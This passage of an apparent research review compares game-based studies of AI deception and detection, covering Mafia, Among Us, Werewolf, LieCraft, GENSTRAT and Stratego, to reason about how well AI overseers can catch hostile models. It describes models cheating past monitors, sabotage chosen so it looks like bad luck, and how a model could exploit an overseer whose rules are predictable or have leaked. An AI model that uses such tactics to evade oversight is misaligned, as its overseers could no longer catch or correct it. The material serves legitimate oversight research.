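Other studies agree that general ability often helps both sides, but they disagree about which side it helps more. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used monitors of three sizes to read the reasoning of models trained to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger monitors caught more cheating, although the largest was only slightly better than the middle one. Stronger models were harder to catch. These models had learned to cheat in training, so detection and evasion can both improve with ability even without a prompt telling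 the model to act as an adversary.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found the opposite of the Mafia result in *Among Us*. They gave 18 models separate ratings for deception and detection, based on 2,054 games in which two impostors hide among five crew members. Models trained to reason were much better impostors than the other models but about as good at detection. The results may differ because Engels and colleagues tested no reasoning models. The ratings also measure more than lying and lie detection, because the crew can win by finishing its tasks and impostors can win by moving around the map well. Mirakhor (2026) tries to separate these skills by asking players what they believe at fixed points in each meeting, across more than 8,700 games.

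In a few cases, general ability doesn't seem to help the overseer at all. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on finding values that didn't belong in the requested field. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible result, and the shortfall had no detectable link to general ability. A 20-line program did the task perfectly. Telling the models what procedure to follow cut their average shortfall from 39.1 points to 16.2. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link with ability, but the result suggests that clear instructions can improve oversight more than using a stronger model can.

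Elicitation can even change which side appears to be gaining. *Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control* rates six newer models as both attackers and monitors. Attackers improved slightly faster with simple prompts and monitors improved slightly faster with refined prompts, but the error bars were wide in both cases.

It's also possible that a difference between two ratings is the wrong formula. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, simplified Mafia until only three players talk: a mafia member, a detective who knows who that is, and a villager whose vote decides the game. If *p* is the chance that the mafia member wins, their formula is

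ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*).

Here *m* is the mafia member's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If *m* − *d* is −1, the mafia member wins 27% of games against a villager with *v* = 1 and 12% against one with *v* = 2. If *m* − *d* is +1, those figures become 73% and 88%.

So a villager who responds more to the arguments does better when the detective is more convincing and worse when the liar is. A single overseer rating can't represent this, because a higher rating always improves the overseer's chances. The formula also suits debate, where a judge who follows the arguments closely benefits only if the honest side argues better.

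Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models. On combinations of models left out of the fit, its squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting an even chance. It was least accurate when it predicted an easy win for the mafia member, the case that matters most for a weak overseer. Larger models had no consistent advantage in any role.

### Cycles that a rating cannot express

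Even a well-measured Elo rating assumes that players can be ranked from weakest to strongest. But skilled players can beat each other in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. If they all meet equally often, each wins half of its games and all three get the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, although the true chance is 90% or 10%.

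The ratings also become less meaningful. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo ratings still settle in such games, but on values that depend on how often each pair meets. If A played B more often than C, A's rating would rise even if A played no differently.

Adding a second number per player can fix this. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) studies a system in which each player has two scores, *u* and *v*, and the log-odds that player *i* beats player *j* are

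*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ.

If everyone's *v* is 1, the log-odds are the difference between the *u* scores, as in Elo. But if A has the scores (1, 0), B has (−1, 1) and C has (0, −1), the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A are all 1, so each wins its favorable pairing 73% of the time. Such scores no longer give a simple ranking. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a related system that gives players one score for skill and another for consistency, and notes that most real games mix an overall order with some cycles.

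Cycles would matter less if they disappeared among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that this is roughly true of many real games. If strategies are stacked by strength, the stack is widest in the middle, where many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles, and narrow at the top and bottom. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) finds this shape in games such as Hex and Connect Four, but a different pattern in three other games of the same class.

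The attack on KataGo fits this view poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that if cycles faded with skill, comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should mostly follow a single ranking. Yet their attacker beats KataGo despite losing to amateurs. The spinning-top picture could be right about cycles among players of similar strength, and a strong program could still be vulnerable to a specialist like this.

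In oversight, the same problem can arise without a full cycle. Suppose one attack method beats overseer P 90% of the time and overseer Q 10% of the time, and a second method does the reverse. Both methods and both overseers get equal ratings, so the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing. But a hostile model that knows which overseer it faces can choose the method that works better against it and win 90% of the time. Readers couldn't see this from the fitted ratings alone, so testers would also need to publish the win rate for each pairing.

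## Board and card games

In Engels and colleagues' oversight wargame, a third model decided the outcome of each move, and its tendencies may have affected the results. Board and card games avoid this problem because the rules determine who won. The opponent also responds to every move, and the game gets harder as the players improve. Playing two strong models against each other can therefore still separate them when both score near 100% on an exam.

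A good result in a famous game may come partly from memory, because models' training data probably includes many chess games and poker guides.

### What chess, poker and Stratego demand

In chess, both players see the whole board, so the difficulty is working out how the opponent could reply over many moves. In poker, some cards are hidden, so a player also has to infer the opponent's hand from the betting. Anyone who bets only with strong hands reveals when they have one. Good players therefore sometimes bluff at random, for the same reason that Odd mixes heads and tails in matching pennies.

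Stratego combines long plans with hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including bombs and a flag, and tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent sees where the pieces stand but learns what a piece is only when it fights. DeepMind (2022) describes the game as one of bluff, information gathering and maneuver. The tree of every way a game could unfold has around 10^535 positions, compared with 10^164 for Texas hold'em poker. Zewe (2026) explains in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that bluffs are hard to plan because each one is worth less the more often a player bluffs.

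Hiding information changes what a familiar game tests. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) note in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that players must then think about how to gather information and what the opponent knows, as well as calculate moves.

### Betting games that no model has seen

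*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memory problem by generating new games. Its program writes rules for two-player card games with betting, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The program tried 12,351 sets of rules and kept 2,000, rejecting, for example, games that ran too long or favored one seat too heavily. The researchers then picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

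One of the 50 games uses eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Alice and Bob each get three cards and 10 chips, and put 3 chips in the pot. They bet for up to two rounds. Between the rounds, each may peek at one of the other's cards, with a 50% risk of losing a chip, and both draw another card. If Alice holds a king after the betting, the two players may swap a random card, and Bob learns from the offer that Alice has a king. The highest total wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3, so a king is worth no more than a 10. A model that relied on its memory of ordinary poker would overvalue its kings.

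Shadarevian and colleagues measured each game on five axes of complexity, using simulations of simple players instead of the models' own results:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can face.
- Temporal contingency is how much the choice between actions depends on unseen cards and later play.
- Opponent dependence is how much that choice depends on who the opponent is.
- Information is how much players gain by taking their own cards into account when they plan.
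- Precision is the cost of choosing something slightly different from the best action.

Temporal contingency is scored from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if betting beats checking by the same amount in every possible future. It is 1 if betting wins a chip and checking loses one in half of the futures, and the reverse happens in the other half. A single bet on a hidden coin would also score 1, though it requires no planning. A high score therefore shows that a game is hard to predict, but not necessarily that it tests planning.

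Twelve models played 40,412 matches, nine of them in April and May 2026 and three in September. Each match was a single deal, and the models remembered nothing from earlier ones. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefited from better cards. The researchers gave each model a rating *α* such that, when model *i* plays model *j*,

expected margin = *α*ᵢ − *α*ⱼ.

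The margin is the difference between the two players' gains, so winning 3 chips from the opponent gives a margin of 6.

| Model | Rating (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
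| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The order of the top four is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 joined in September and met only three to five opponents each. Counting wins instead of chips also changes the order somewhat.

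Harder games separated the models more clearly. The gap between the best and worst models grew with temporal contingency, from 1.8 chips in the lowest third of games to 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the highest. Some of the increase comes from higher stakes. On the eight hardest games overall, the gap was 1.7 times its usual size in chips, but only 1.35 times after the researchers adjusted for the stakes.

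### Play against a perfect opponent

Those ratings only compare the models with one another. For 27 of the 50 games, Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated an equilibrium strategy to serve as a fixed standard. Ten models played 1,080 matches against it, taking both seats of each deal, so the best they could do on average was break even. The five leading models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

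The researchers also scored single decisions by their regret, meaning the chips a player gives up by not choosing the best action:

regret = *Q*(best action) − *Q*(chosen action).

Here *Q* is the average result of an action if both sides play the rest of the deal at equilibrium. If calling a bet gains 2 chips on average and folding loses 1, folding has a regret of 3 chips and calling has none.

GPT-6 Astra made 99.1% of its decisions with zero regret in the 24 games where decisions could be scored. For the leading models as a group, the share of zero-regret decisions fell from 98% in the easiest third of games to 93% in the hardest. The weakest models' share fell from 89% to 69%, while GPT-6 Astra's never dropped below 98.6%. But only two of the 16 games in the hardest third were small enough to score. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect play is therefore strong for small games but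 much weaker for the games that best distinguish between models.

A player can also break even with no regret and still be exploitable. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads has zero regret by this measure but is as exploitable as possible in that game.

Shadarevian and colleagues tested for this by giving models the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium calls for a random choice. No model randomized as the equilibrium requires, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. An opponent who knew GPT-6 Astra's habits could gain about 0.02 chips a deal, compared with 0.06 against the leading models on average and 0.13 against the weakest. These losses are small, but they are estimates for a model that otherwise plays perfectly.

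The same habit could do more harm in oversight. In the earlier example, the overseer kept the average loss to 0.75 by choosing at random what to check, with a three-in-four chance of picking the payment code. An AI overseer that always gave the more common answer would check the payment code every time, so a hostile model could hide a flaw in the reporting code and do 1 unit of damage every time. A program that draws random numbers would easily solve this.

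The games also provide evidence on whether an overseer would make the same choices as the model it checks. On identical prompts, models of similar strength chose the same action more often than other pairs did. After the researchers controlled for strength, models from the same developer agreed no more often than other pairs. Choosing an overseer from a different developer might therefore add less variety than expected. But strong models also agree because they choose correctly, so this is weaker evidence about shared mistakes than the studies of errors described earlier.

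### Knowing the opponent's strategy

Equilibrium play is a safe choice against a strong opponent, but it doesn't take full advantage of a weak one. To test how well models can exploit an opponent's weaknesses, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies, as programs, for 20 of the games. Other models then played against the programs, with or without a full description of the strategy. In five of the solved games, the researchers could calculate the worst and best possible responses to each program, which they scored as 0 and 1.

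| Player | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are within sampling error. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the opponent's rules, they found almost the best response available. Over a larger set of games, disclosing those rules was worth an average of 0.72 chips a game.

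An overseer with fixed rules is in a similar position to these programs. If its rules leaked, a capable model might be able to exploit them almost fully, at least if they were simple enough to describe in a prompt. Hiding the programs' rules lowered the models' scores, but the models still closed most of the gap between the worst response's score and the best's. Sound play that ignores the opponent may earn much of that, so the scores with hidden rules don't show that the models had worked out which opponent they were facing.

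Another model graded the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves in these games. Careful reasoning about a player's own cards was associated with higher winnings in games where those cards mattered most, as was planning ahead in games with high temporal contingency. Models that reasoned more about the opponent did not yet do better, even in games with high opponent dependence. The gap between strong and weak models was also smaller in those games.

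This is probably because a single deal gives a model almost no information about its opponent. The disclosure test shows that reliable knowledge of an opponent is valuable, but without it a model has to guess.

In one three-card game, a model could lose heavily by misjudging its opponent. Both players know who holds the queen, and that player knows the opponent has the king or the jack. At equilibrium, the opponent bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times out of 13, so the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. Most models rarely bluffed, so GPT-5.4 did well by folding its queens. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which always called. Astra ranked first overall, but its rating for this game was −0.95.

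An opponent who always calls also calls when the player has a strong hand, so someone who bluffed exactly 9 times out of 13 would have made up for those losses with kings. A player who bluffed every time would not have, so GPT-6 Astra's tendency to repeat one answer may have hurt it here.

Shadarevian and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning effort, which is relevant to whether hard plans must appear in a model's written reasoning. In all four model families they tested, the high-effort version won 0.06 to 0.53 more chips per game. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was clearly more than chance, and it came from just three games. The low-effort versions could still reason, so the test doesn't show how well the models would plan without writing anything down.

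### Chess, poker and Werewolf

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of three well-known games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. They used leading models as of February 2026, which are older than the newest models in GENSTRAT.

In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. Each model received the position and earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and lost if it gave four illegal answers in a row. The models played nearly equally well in the opening, but the differences grew later in the game, when the weaker models also proposed more illegal moves. The weakest often needed more than ten retries in a game. A chess rating therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of the board.

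The poker tournament covered 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em, or 20,000 for each pair of models. The models played every deal twice with the cards swapped, which removes much of the luck. They played in blocks of 100 hands and could see all earlier hands in the block, including the opponent's cards. This gave them a chance to learn an opponent's habits, which the single deals in GENSTRAT did not allow.

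Werewolf works like Mafia, one of the four oversight games, but this version has eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. Among the villagers, a seer learns one player's role each night and a doctor protects one player. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles under the usual rules, the villagers won 73.4% of games, because the seer could reveal itself at once and the doctor could protect it every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules, for example by banning the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, and the villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%. The tournament then ran for 31,472 games.

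The table shows the eight models that played all three games. The poker score is the number of big blinds a model won per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. The Werewolf rating separates a model's skill from the luck of its role, and zero means breaking even.

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | +0.10% |
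| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |

The Elo scale starts at zero for the weakest chess player, DeepSeek V3.2, so these numbers aren't comparable with human ratings.

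Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where it played too cautiously. When it had posted the big blind and the opponent raised, it folded 43.8% of the time, more than any other model. GPT-5.2 folded 7.6% of the time in the same position and was the only model to beat every opponent.

GPT-5 mini had the opposite problem. It raised with nearly every hand when it acted first, and lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Folding every hand would have lost at most 75, since a player posts half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Even so, GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third overall, because it made most of its profit from large wins against a few of them. As with Elo ratings, a player's overall poker result may not show how it would do against a particular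 opponent.

### One ability or several

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that models' strength is not consistent across games. The rank correlation between two games is 1 if the models rank in the same order in both, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the eight models in the table, it is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker.

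GENSTRAT seems to show the opposite. Before any matches were played, Shadarevian and colleagues used the original ratings to predict how ten models would rank on ten new betting games. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. On ten card games without betting, the correlation was 0.83. The original ranking also held for six quite different games they built, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The last column below gives the correlation for only the five leading models that played them.

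| New game | Correlation, all ten models | Correlation, five leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (secret goals and accusations) | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| Market Salad (drafting cards) | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Declare Race (timing and bluffing) | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Board game with hidden tiles | 0.79 | −0.4 |
| Repeated market | 0.78 | 0.1 |
| Contract negotiation | 0.82 | 0.6 |
| All six combined | 0.95 | 0.7 |

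Correlations across five models are very imprecise, but the drop helps explain how both results can hold. GENSTRAT included models as weak as Llama 3.3 70B. More than half of the weakest models' deficit came from deals in which they held weak hands, and the mistake that lost them the most was calling bets with those hands. A model that makes basic mistakes like this will probably lose at almost any game. The leading models rarely make them, so their order depends more on what each game requires. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. Most of Game Arena's models were close to the frontier when it ran, so its rankings reflect more of these strengths at particular games.

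The six games together match the original ranking better than any one of them does, because averaging the results partly cancels out a model's strengths and weaknesses in different games. Game Arena reports its three games separately.

Familiarity with chess may also affect the ratings. Developers' training data can contain very different amounts of chess, so Claude Opus 4.5's low chess rating may reflect weak chess knowledge more than weak planning. GENSTRAT's games are new to every model, and each model receives a rulebook and a list of legal actions.

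Strategic skill in games seems to combine one shared ability with several narrower ones. Shadarevian and colleagues found that a single factor explained 38% of the variation in models' strength from game to game. The shared ability also differs somewhat from general capability. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score of the models compared on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) but ranked only sixth on the betting games. LMArena scores had a correlation of 0.72 with results on the six new games, compared with 0.95 for GENSTRAT's ratings. GENSTRAT's ratings still predicted those results after the researchers controlled for LMArena scores, although the margin of error is wide because the comparison covers only ten models.

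A rating based on many unfamiliar games would probably measure a planning gap better than a general capability score or a result in one famous game. It can sort models into broad levels of strength, but two models at the same level could still differ a lot on a particular oversight task. Neither tournament included human players, so their results don't measure how far a model is ahead of or behind a human overseer.

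### A specialist at Stratego

Stratego does allow a comparison with humans, though the AI was built specifically for the game. Ataraxos, a system from researchers at four US universities, beat Pim Niemeijer in a 20-game series. Niemeijer has won four world championships and ranked first for more than 600 weeks. According to the researchers' game archive, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. That is 85% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Zewe reports that no earlier AI had beaten top Stratego players by a large margin.

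Ataraxos learned Stratego by playing 163 million games against itself. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes a second neural network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. When choosing a move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces rather than going through every possible one, simulates what could follow from each candidate move and compares the results.

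Ataraxos took little computing power to train. According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), the researchers used 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train a second network. Ataraxos needed about 34 times fewer practice games than DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, and played better. It changed its strategy a lot early in training and less later, which was meant to keep it from cycling through strategies that each beat the one before.

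Ataraxos kept the same strategy throughout the series, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses knowing that it wouldn't adapt. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. But the series had only 20 games, far less practice than the attackers had against KataGo. Niemeijer, one of the best human players, couldn't find such a weakness in three weeks, although a program trained specifically to beat Ataraxos still might.

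The result shows that a model can plan with hidden information well beyond the best human level without being huge. It doesn't measure what general models can do, since Ataraxos can't read the rules of a new game and start playing. InternetUA reports that the same method also beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game, and the best programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

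This kind of training needs a fast and accurate simulator. The Ataraxos team built one that runs millions of moves per second, but a company's network would be much harder to simulate because nobody can list all the possible moves.

If a task can be simulated, a general model might not need to plan well itself, because it could write and train a specialist system to plan for it. Shadarevian and colleagues cite recent work in which language-model agents discovered general game-playing algorithms, which were tested on more than 400 games. Game Arena gave its models no tools, so its scores could greatly understate how well the same models would play if they could build their own tools.

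## Games of hidden roles, persuasion and trade

In most card and board games, players know who their opponent is and that the opponent wants to win, but in hidden-role games a few players secretly belong to the other side, and everyone else has to find them by talking. Players can lie freely, but a lie has to fit what other players saw and what the liar says later. In games of alliance and trade, players also have to judge how long a partner will keep a promise. A model that opposed its overseers would face similar questions, such as whether they would believe its explanation or whether another model would keep its secret.

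### One Night Ultimate Werewolf

The researcher who proposed the term "flexible adversarial strategy under uncertainty" wanted a rough way to measure it and first considered Mafia. However, either side in Mafia can make the conversation irrelevant. If villagers learn to suspect whoever argued for removing an innocent player, the mafia can stop arguing and behave exactly like villagers. If the mafia learns to steer the vote, villagers can ignore the discussion and vote at random, which wins them almost half of small games by the earlier calculation. The detective and doctor roles add some strategy, but the researcher considered it only a small guessing game.

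The author also quickly rejected Diplomacy, a board game about war and shifting alliances between European powers, without ever having played it. It seemed to depend too much on searching through possible moves, and its private messages make a game slow to read afterwards.

One Night Ultimate Werewolf has a single night, in which some players look at or swap role cards, followed by one discussion and one vote. The villagers win if they vote out a werewolf. Players' cards can be swapped without their knowledge, so they may be unsure which side they are on, and even villagers have reasons to lie. For example, Alice might falsely claim to have swapped Bob's card with Charlie's. If Bob started as a werewolf, he may then admit it, thinking that Charlie now has the werewolf card.

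In the test, five models played under pseudonyms with eight role cards, including two werewolves and a minion who helps them. They exchanged five rounds of simultaneous messages. The night's events were random but repeatable, so the author could replay the same night with different players. The author filled every seat with one baseline model, counted how often each side won, and then replaced only the models playing werewolves, instead of calculating Elo ratings.

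GPT-5 mini was too weak a baseline. In its first game, Alice announced that she was now a werewolf and Bob revealed that he had started as one, but the group voted out Charlie, who had told the truth from the beginning. With Gemini 3 Flash in every seat, play after the same night was more sensible. Alice lied about the card she had taken, two other players' claims contradicted her, and she changed her story and lost.

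Two leading models of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then played as the werewolves. Neither did better than Gemini 3 Flash. Each won some games that Flash had lost and lost about as many that Flash had won, but the games with changed results were different for each model. This looks more like luck than skill. The exact win rates are unreliable because the text describes 100 games while a table of outcomes adds up to 133. Even with 100 games per model, an improvement of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

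Game Arena's Werewolf ratings put Gemini 3 Pro only just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, which is also some evidence that these models' progress in coding had not carried over to this kind of game. But the stronger werewolves were talking to villagers played by Flash. In Costa and Vicente's formula, skill at deceiving makes little difference if the voter hardly responds to arguments, and Flash may not follow an argument closely enough for a better liar to benefit. The stronger models might have done better against more attentive villagers, and developers have since released much stronger models.

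### Winning without deceiving

Impostors in *Among Us* kill crewmates and try to avoid being voted out at meetings. The ratings that put reasoning models well ahead as impostors were based on wins, and an impostor can win by killing crewmates unseen, without persuading anyone.

To measure deception separately from winning, Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, built AmongUs-X, which asks players during meetings for their beliefs about one another. It records both the probabilities a model states and probabilities calculated from how likely the model is to give each possible answer. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 40% chance that Red is the impostor. If Red gives an alibi and the figure falls to 20%, the alibi worked, regardless of who wins the game. If the figure stays at 40% and Red wins by killing the last witnesses, Red won without deceiving anyone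 at that meeting.

This only works if the answers contain real information. Mirakhor found that the crew's beliefs were well calibrated, so when models put the chance at 70%, they were right about 70% of the time.

AmongUs-X covers 21 model families and scores eight separate skills. Models' win-based ratings as crewmates had a correlation of 0.81 with their skill at detecting impostors, but their ratings as impostors had a correlation of only 0.22 with their skill at deceiving the crew. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation, which is about 66% for detection and 5% for deception. Two other rating methods didn't raise the figure for deception. Impostor ratings were more closely related to how well the impostors survived, with a correlation of 0.47, though that still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

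When one model played every role, all the models scored below zero on deception, so their talk seems to have made them look more suspicious on average. Among open models, the larger ones were better at detection but no better at deception. The stronger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also beat the cheaper ones at detection and had more influence on other players, but the difference in deception was negligible.

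These results cast doubt on the earlier finding about reasoning models, because those models' high ratings as impostors may have come from moving and surviving well. The results also fit the Mafia skill curves, in which general ability helped villagers more than the mafia.

The software around the models had a large effect too. AmongUs-X holds its debates in stages, and removing the stages lowered the crew's accuracy at voting out impostors by 21.6 percentage points. A program that checked crewmates' statements cut the share containing made-up facts from 26.3% to 7.8%. Comparing one model's detection score with another's deception score requires holding all of these factors fixed.

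### Choosing to deceive

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose their role, whereas Among Us assigns the role of impostor. Before each of three missions, five players secretly decide whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and by correctly accusing a defector, while defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging it without being accused. The game uses the same rules with ten stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital allocating care and an insurer handling claims.

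Sabotage in this game can look like bad luck, because each player chooses from a small hand of cards and a cooperator sometimes has nothing useful to play. Three harmful cards are enough for a lone defector to earn the bonus, and Olson and colleagues calculate that five cooperators playing as well as possible would still play that many about 9% of the time. A defector who plays exactly three therefore leaves little evidence of sabotage.

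The scoring of accusations also discourages guessing. With one defector among the other four players, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one loses 1.25, and accusing nobody earns 0.5. If *p* is the chance that the accusation is right, accusing is worthwhile when

4*p* − 1.25(1 − *p*) > 0.5,

which means that *p* has to be more than one in three. Random guessing would be right only one time in four.

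Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models, all now old. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to defect most often, 80% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 5% of the time. Yet Claude was the most successful defector, winning nearly half of the games in which it defected, and Gemini was the most accurate at identifying defectors. A single score for "deception" would hide the difference between how often a model chooses to deceive and how well it does so.

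However, over 90% of Claude's defections were in two stories, the fantasy quest and a crime story with the moral roles reversed. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would deceive in the hospital story, where it always cooperated.

Olson and colleagues also tested open models after removing their tendency to refuse requests. The altered models defected more often, by a large margin in the Gemma and DeepSeek families, but did worse at achieving their goals. Removing a model's reluctance to deceive therefore does not necessarily make it deceive as well as it can.

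Across the 12 models, better detectors also tended to be better saboteurs, which seems to conflict with AmongUs-X. The most likely reason is that *LieCraft* counts a defector as successful if it outscores the cooperators, which a good card player could do without changing what anyone believes.

### Illegal moves and specialist training

A model can also win because its opponents break the rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents and played 29,571 games. In one of the games, Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops between battlefields. In another, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, players talk and then privately choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The competition also included Codenames, a game of one-word clues for teams of two, and Secret Mafia, which has six players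 with hidden roles.

| Game | Final-stage games | Games with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% |

Most of the errors in Secret Mafia were invalid moves, and in 45 cases a player tried to protect someone who was already out. The software corrected some of these errors so that play could continue, and a few models made a disproportionate share of them. Even so, the organizers warn that the Mafia rankings may reflect surviving other players' errors as much as strategy, which makes the rankings least reliable in the game that most closely resembles facing a hidden opponent.

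The competition also showed how much results depend on elicitation. In the three games other than Mafia, the team In2AI came first with an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, narrowly ahead of a team that prompted the far larger GPT-5. In Mafia, one team added a module for memory and deduction to its model, and the model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The win rate rose to 45% with the same design after the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model. Another team raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%.

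Several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as mafia, and suspected that training chat models to be truthful was the cause. In *LieCraft*, too, successful deceivers mostly used insinuation or shifted the blame, and rarely stated a falsehood. Like the refusals that lowered some models' scores as red-teamers, this reluctance may make a model look less skilled than it is. The Werewolf and Among Us tests relied on prompting, so their low deception scores are best read as lower bounds on the models' ability to deceive.

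### People and simple programs

Most studies of these games compare models only with other models. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) is an exception and uses games between people as a baseline. In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority and a secret fascist minority elect governments, which then choose policies in private. Programs that followed simple rules voted the same way as expert human players 86.7% of the time, while the language model Llama 3.1 70B did so 59.7% of the time. Since each vote is yes or no, random voting would match the experts about half the time.

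Disagreeing with experts doesn't always mean playing badly, because an unusual vote can be a good one, but the models also did poorly on other measures. Models playing as fascists often gave away hidden information, and their games were about 40% shorter than those between people. Asking the models to reason step by step or keep notes didn't help, and lowered some fascist win rates by up to 23.2%. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the study is more useful as an example of how to compare models with people than as evidence of how well the best current models would do.

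In *CATTLE TRADE*, Müller and Müller (2026) found a similar weakness in newer but inexpensive models. In this game, four players buy animals at auction and try to collect complete sets. They can also challenge each other to a trade by offering money cards face down. Some money cards are worth nothing, so three face-down cards could be worth 150 coins or zero. The other player can accept without looking or make a hidden counteroffer, and any counteroffer worth more than zero beats a bluff of zero.

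In a ranking based on 98 games, a simple program that tracked every visible card and estimated each rival's money finished ahead of six of the seven language models, which had received the same information. Only Gemini 3 Flash ranked higher. Some models bid more than they owned, some raised their own bids, and some started trades when they had no money. In games against three simple programs of this kind, where an even share of wins would be 25%, Gemini 3 Flash won 68%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50%, DeepSeek V3.2 won 11%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none.

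Müller and Müller set the models' reasoning effort to low, which probably hurt their performance. An overseer could use a similar program to record every claim a model makes and check it against the logs.

The best-known result in a game of negotiation and alliances dates from 2022, when Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, including the negotiations. Cicero combined a language model with search and self-play designed for that game, so it resembles the Stratego specialist Ataraxos more than a general model given only the rules. It showed that language models can contribute to human-level negotiation when another system plans the moves.

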